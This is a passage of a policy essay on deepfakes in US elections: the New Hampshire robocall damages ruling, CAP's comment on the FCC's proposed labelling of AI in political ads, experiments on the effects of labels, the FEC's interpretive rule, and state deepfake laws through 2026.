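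The acquittal did not block the lawsuit, because civil plaintiffs only have to show that their claims are more likely true than not. Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation had argued that the call was at most misinformation, and that all three voters had recognised the fake and voted anyway. McAuliffe answered in March 2025 that the Voting Rights Act forbids *attempts* to intimidate voters, so a "clumsy and unsuccessful" attempt still counts. The League of Women Voters and the three voters settled with the corporate defendants that year, leaving Kramer as the only remaining defendant.

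Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc set out the damages in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Each voter was due $500 under the TCPA, the federal robocall law, and $2,000 under the state laws. Saint-Marc tripled both amounts because Kramer had acted knowingly, which brought each voter's total to $7,500, including $1,500 under the TCPA. The injunction bars Kramer from using deepfakes of people without their consent in automated calls about any US election. Judge McAuliffe approved the recommendation in an *Order* (2025) of 20 November after nobody objected.

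The result is a fairly weak precedent, although the League called it a "critical precedent". Kramer never appeared in court, so nobody argued the other side and the judges took the voters' factual allegations as true. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, which courts disagree about. In December 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers were still considering what to do if Kramer did not pay.

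## CAP's case for labelling AI-generated political ads

The FCC did not need a new rule to restrict AI voices in robocalls, but its existing rules did not cover AI in political ads on television and radio, so it had to propose one. It adopted the proposal on 10 July 2024, with commissioners Brendan Carr and Nathan Simington dissenting, and published it in the Federal Register (2024) on 5 August. CAP filed a comment in support on 4 September, the deadline for the first round of comments.

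### What a station would have to do

When a station agreed to sell time for a political ad, it would have to tell the buyer that the station must announce any AI-generated content, and ask whether the ad contained any. If the buyer said no, the station would have nothing more to do.

If the buyer said yes, the station would have to tell its audience just before the ad or during it. On radio, a clear voice would say: "The following message contains information generated in whole or in part by artificial intelligence." A television station could broadcast the same spoken message or show it on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4 percent of the picture's height. The station would also add a notice to its political file, the public record it must keep of the political advertising time it sells.

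The rule would cover ads by candidates for federal and state office as well as issue ads, which argue about a policy or a ballot measure. It would also apply to cable and satellite companies for the programming they control, and it would not ban anything.

The FCC proposed to define AI-generated content as "an image, audio, or video that has been generated using computational technology" or another machine-based system, and depicts a person's appearance, speech or conduct, or an event or situation. It gave human-sounding AI voices and human-looking AI actors as examples.

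The FCC asked what a station should do if a "credible third party" told it that an ad contained AI-generated content after the buyer had denied it or ignored the question. The options it raised were to go back to the buyer, add the label itself, or do both. The FCC did not say who would count as credible.

### Whose job is it?

Opponents said that Congress had given this job to the FEC. Its chairman, Cooksey (2024), told the FCC so in a letter that June, and the Heritage Foundation (2024), a conservative think tank, repeated the point in its own comment. The Center for American Progress (2024) replied that the FEC's disclaimer rules reach only four kinds of communication:

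- public communications by a federal candidate or a political committee;
- those by anyone that expressly call for the election or defeat of a federal candidate;
- those that ask for campaign contributions;
- broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate shortly before an election (60 days for a general election, 30 for a primary) and target the relevant voters.

Many political ads fall outside all four. CAP's examples include a non-profit's reminder that early voting has begun, an ad for a candidate for state office, and an ad about a ballot measure. The FCC already requires stations to say who paid for such ads, so asking for one more notice would not intrude on the FEC's jurisdiction.

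The two agencies do overlap on ads about federal candidates. Carr, Simington and Cooksey all relied on *Galliano v. United States Postal Service*, a 1988 appeals court decision that calls the FEC "the exclusive administrative arbiter" of certain disclaimers. The Postal Service had accused a political committee of raising money by mail under false pretences, including a misleading name. The court held that only the FEC could police the name and the sponsorship disclaimer. But as CAP pointed out, the next sentence of the decision left the Postal Service free to act on other false statements, such as the committee's claim to have raised over half a million dollars in 1982.

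CAP's reading is fuller than the commissioners', and it shows that a second agency may enforce its own laws against political mail. But it does not quite settle the matter, because the Postal Service was enforcing a statute against false representations, while the FCC wanted to add a disclaimer, which is closer to what the court reserved for the FEC.

A victory on *Galliano* would have removed an obstacle, but the FCC would still have needed a law that let it act. It proposed to rely mainly on its general power to make rules in the public interest. Carr (2024), in *Statement of Commissioner Brendan Carr, Dissenting*, argued that Congress had limited the agency to specific tasks with political ads: equal access for candidates, public records and the naming of sponsors. The FCC asked commenters whether it had the authority, and conceded that its general power did not extend to cable operators.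 CAP's comment does not say which statute would support the rule. This was probably its most serious omission, because the Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

### One ad on three screens

Carr predicted that the rule would "mire voters in confusion", since an ad would carry a label on television but not on a streaming service or social media site. The Heritage Foundation added that viewers used to labels on television might assume an unlabelled ad online was genuine.

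CAP answered that this mismatch already existed in reverse. Google had required advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content in election ads since November 2023. Meta had required disclosure since January 2024 for political and social-issue ads with realistic images, video or audio of things that did not happen.

A group campaigning for a ballot measure could use AI to make an ad showing a cheering crowd at a rally that never happened, and run the same ad everywhere.

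| Where the ad runs | What the advertiser or station must do | What the viewer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | The advertiser tells Meta, because the ad shows a realistic event that did not happen | A notice near the "paid for by" line |
| YouTube | The advertiser ticks a box, if Google classes the ad as an election ad | A notice from Google or a prominent one from the advertiser |
| Television, under existing rules | The station names the sponsor | Nothing about AI |
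| Television, under the FCC proposal | The station asks the buyer, announces the AI content and records it | A spoken or written notice |

The FEC would have no authority over this ad because it concerns no federal candidate, so the example supports CAP's case. CAP's reply to Carr is convincing about Facebook and YouTube but weaker about streaming services, where its only example was Hulu. In 2022, Hulu announced that it would align its political ad policies with those of Disney's cable networks. CAP hoped that an FCC standard would encourage other companies to follow.

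The FCC's definition also matched the platforms' rules less closely than CAP suggested. Meta's rule applies only to realistic content, a limit the FCC's definition doesn't have. If the group replaced its crowd with an obviously computer-generated cartoon, Facebook would not require a notice, but a television station might have to give one.

CAP also compared the proposal with other rules on television. ABC, NBCUniversal and TelevisaUnivision require advertisers to disclose dramatisations or re-enactments. The FCC restricts hoaxes about crimes and catastrophes, but presumes that a programme clearly labelled as fiction will not cause harm. The Federal Trade Commission lets companies use disclaimers to keep an ad from being deceptive. These examples show that viewers are used to disclaimers, but they are weak evidence that the government can legally require this one, because network standards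 are private and the law protects political speech more strongly than commercial advertising.

### A question on a form

CAP's most practical argument was that labelling would add little work. Many stations already require political advertisers to complete a standard form from the broadcasters' trade association before buying airtime. CAP said stations could add a question about AI to the form. Production teams generally keep records of where each image and clip came from, so the buyer should be able to answer.

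CAP also suggested that the political file could include a time stamp and a description of the AI content, so that the public could find it. An entry for the invented crowd might state that the rally shown between the tenth and fourteenth seconds never happened. This would answer Carr's complaint that viewers would learn an ad contained AI but not which part, and CAP noted that Carr "in theory should agree". But the details would be in the file, which few voters read, and not on the screen.

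They would still help reporters and researchers, who had trouble with the platforms' labels. The New York University team writing for Brookings had to search Meta's and Google's ad archives by eye for a small grey line reading "digitally created", because neither company included the label in its downloadable data. The FCC's political files might not have been much easier to use, since the agency described their contents as generally unstructured, unlike a table or database.

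CAP told stations to handle complaints the way they handle claims that an ad is defamatory. The station asks the sponsor to respond and supply evidence, and the station's lawyer decides whether to pull the ad. CAP described this procedure for ads from outside groups, where it makes sense, but it does not work for candidates' ads because federal law forbids stations to censor them, even when they contain libel. If a campaign falsely denied using AI, the station could not pull the ad, and CAP did not say what the station should do instead. Carr had raised this conflict in July.

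Carr also expected partisans to flood stations with complaints to discredit their opponents' ads. CAP's procedure gives stations a way to handle individual complaints but does nothing to discourage people from making them.

### Free speech and ordinary editing

FIRE (2024), the free-speech group, said that the FCC's "reach exceeds its grasp" and objected to the rule as compelled speech, meaning that the government would be forcing someone to deliver its message. In its comment, CAP says little about the First Amendment except that scholars of every school want an informed public. CAP could have pointed out that the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers naming the sponsors of political ads in *Citizens United* in 2010. An AI label differs from those disclaimers, though, because it may suggest that the ad's content is false rather than just identify who is speaking.

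This matters more if the label ends up on honest ads. Carr thought the definition could cover computer graphics, image cropping and tools that improve the sound of a voice. The Heritage Foundation added colour correction. Carr expected lawyers to tell clients to label every political ad to be safe. In a footnote, CAP described the definition as covering something "not real, but rather fabricated by a computer". That rule is sensible, but narrower than the FCC's. CAP quoted Meta's list of realistic fakes in the same comment and could have urged the FCC to adopt it.

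Carr also asked, "Why stop at AI?" The FCC's rule would not have required a campaign to label an ad that misled people by putting a false caption on a genuine clip. Such tricks were more common than AI fakes in 2024, so the rule would have missed much of that election's deception. CAP did not address this. A partial rule may still be worth having, but viewers might trust unlabelled clips more than they should.

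### What labels do to viewers

CAP cited no experiments on whether AI labels work, and most of the useful ones came out later. In October 2024, New York University's Center on Technology Policy published *In Disclaimers We Trust*, the closest test of the label the FCC was considering. About 1,000 people watched ads for fictional candidates, according to Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads*. Some ads had no label. Others had Michigan's, which says the video was "manipulated", or Florida's, which says it was made "in whole or in part" with generative AI. Florida's wording is very close to the FCC's.

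The labels made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the ad, but the effects were small. Lead researcher Scott Brennen explained in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) that this was partly because many people missed the label. As many as 37 percent did not recall seeing one. The labels lowered viewers' ratings of candidates from their own party and candidates with no party, but not of candidates from the other party, whom they already rated low.

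Viewers who saw the label on an attack ad trusted the attacking candidate less, but their opinion of the person under attack did not change. A label might therefore discourage campaigns from using deepfakes even if it does not undo the harm to the target.

Political consultants found that AI disclaimers can hurt honest ads. The foundation of their trade association made two versions of an ad for an imaginary mayoral candidate, one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions and one without any AI. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reported that approval fell sharply when a disclaimer appeared, and that viewers became more sceptical even of the ad without AI. Consultants have an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the finding is still a problem for a definition as broad as the FCC's. *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures*, from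 the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a loss of trust means "the disclosure is working". That is a fair answer when an ad is deceptive, but not when a campaign has used AI only to clean up the sound.

Larger experiments with social media posts also suggest that the wording matters. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images, with or without a label. Labels of all kinds slightly reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 and a "manipulated" label by 0.27. The "AI-generated" labels hardly changed people's willingness to share or like a post. In the second experiment, the largest reduction, 0.34, came from a label that combined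 a mention of AI with a warning that the image could mislead people, a warning absent from the FCC's sentence.

A blunt warning works better, but the video still influences many viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 percent of viewers judged the official guilty because of the video. Among those warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 47 percent still did, including some who believed the warning. The exact figure means little, because the warned group had only 34 people and all of them knew the story was fictional. But a second deepfake, of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, gave similar results of 87.5 percent without the warning and 56 percent with it.

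Labels may have no effect when the message is an argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested AI-written policy messages on 1,601 Americans. In their 2025 preprint, nearly 95 percent of those who saw an authorship label believed the label, yet they found the message just as persuasive. This seems reasonable, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. Labels do help with a fabricated confession, but CAP's comment made the benefit sound more certain than these results allow.

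### The FEC's narrower answer

While the FCC was considering labels, the FEC was deciding whether existing law already banned some deepfakes. In 2023, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked the FEC to clarify that the ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deceptive AI content. The ban prohibits federal candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for an opponent in a way that damages the opponent.

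The FEC's commissioners deadlocked in June 2023 on whether to ask for public comments. Public Citizen filed a new petition on 13 July, and the commission accepted comments on it until 16 October. The Democratic National Committee was among the petition's supporters, which later let Carr call the FCC's plan an echo of a Democratic initiative, although the petition sought to apply a ban on fraud and the FCC wanted labels.

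In September 2024, the same month CAP sent its comment to the FCC, the FEC declined to write a new rule. It instead issued an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law and adds no new duty. The FEC said the ban applies whatever technology a candidate uses. A campaign that faked an opponent's voice to announce a withdrawal could therefore break the law.

The interpretive rule requires no labels and does not help with most of the ads CAP was worried about. The ban on impersonating an opponent does not apply to ballot measures, state races, or outside groups that are not acting for a candidate. It probably would not cover the Republican Senate committee's 2026 deepfake of James Talarico either, since the committee is not a candidate.

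### The law by late 2026

Carr said in October 2024 that the FCC was unlikely to finish its rule before the election (Broadband Breakfast, *AI in Political Ads Rule Unlikely Before Election*, 2024). He became the agency's chairman in January 2025, which made a later rule improbable too. In June 2026, the law firm Wiley wrote in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) that federal law did not yet regulate deepfake ads.

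The FEC could not make rules for much of this time because departures in the spring of 2025 left it without the four commissioners it needs for a quorum. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan bill to ban deceptive AI-generated depictions of federal candidates, passed a Senate committee in May 2024 but did not become law.

State legislatures did much more. The FCC counted eleven states with laws on political deepfakes in July 2024, and two years later Wiley counted more than 30. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a National Conference of State Legislatures count of at least 29. Most of these laws, including those in New Mexico and Mississippi, require a label. Maryland and Texas prohibit realistic impersonations meant to deceive voters, and Montana and Virginia let candidates sue over the use of their likeness.

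The state laws have gaps that the FCC's rule would not have had. Many apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and many cover only content intended to harm a candidate. Some exempt ads that broadcasters carry. But most of the labelling laws apply only when an ad shows a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, so they avoid the FCC rule's problem with ordinary editing, though they also would not cover the invented crowd.

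Courts have overturned deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws did not properly exempt satire, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Legislators can add an exemption, but it may be hard to apply. In June 2026, a group aligned with Donald Trump announced a six-figure ad campaign in Texas featuring an AI-generated Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" that praised gender transitions for minors. Few viewers would think Talarico had really sung it, but some might believe the song described his views.
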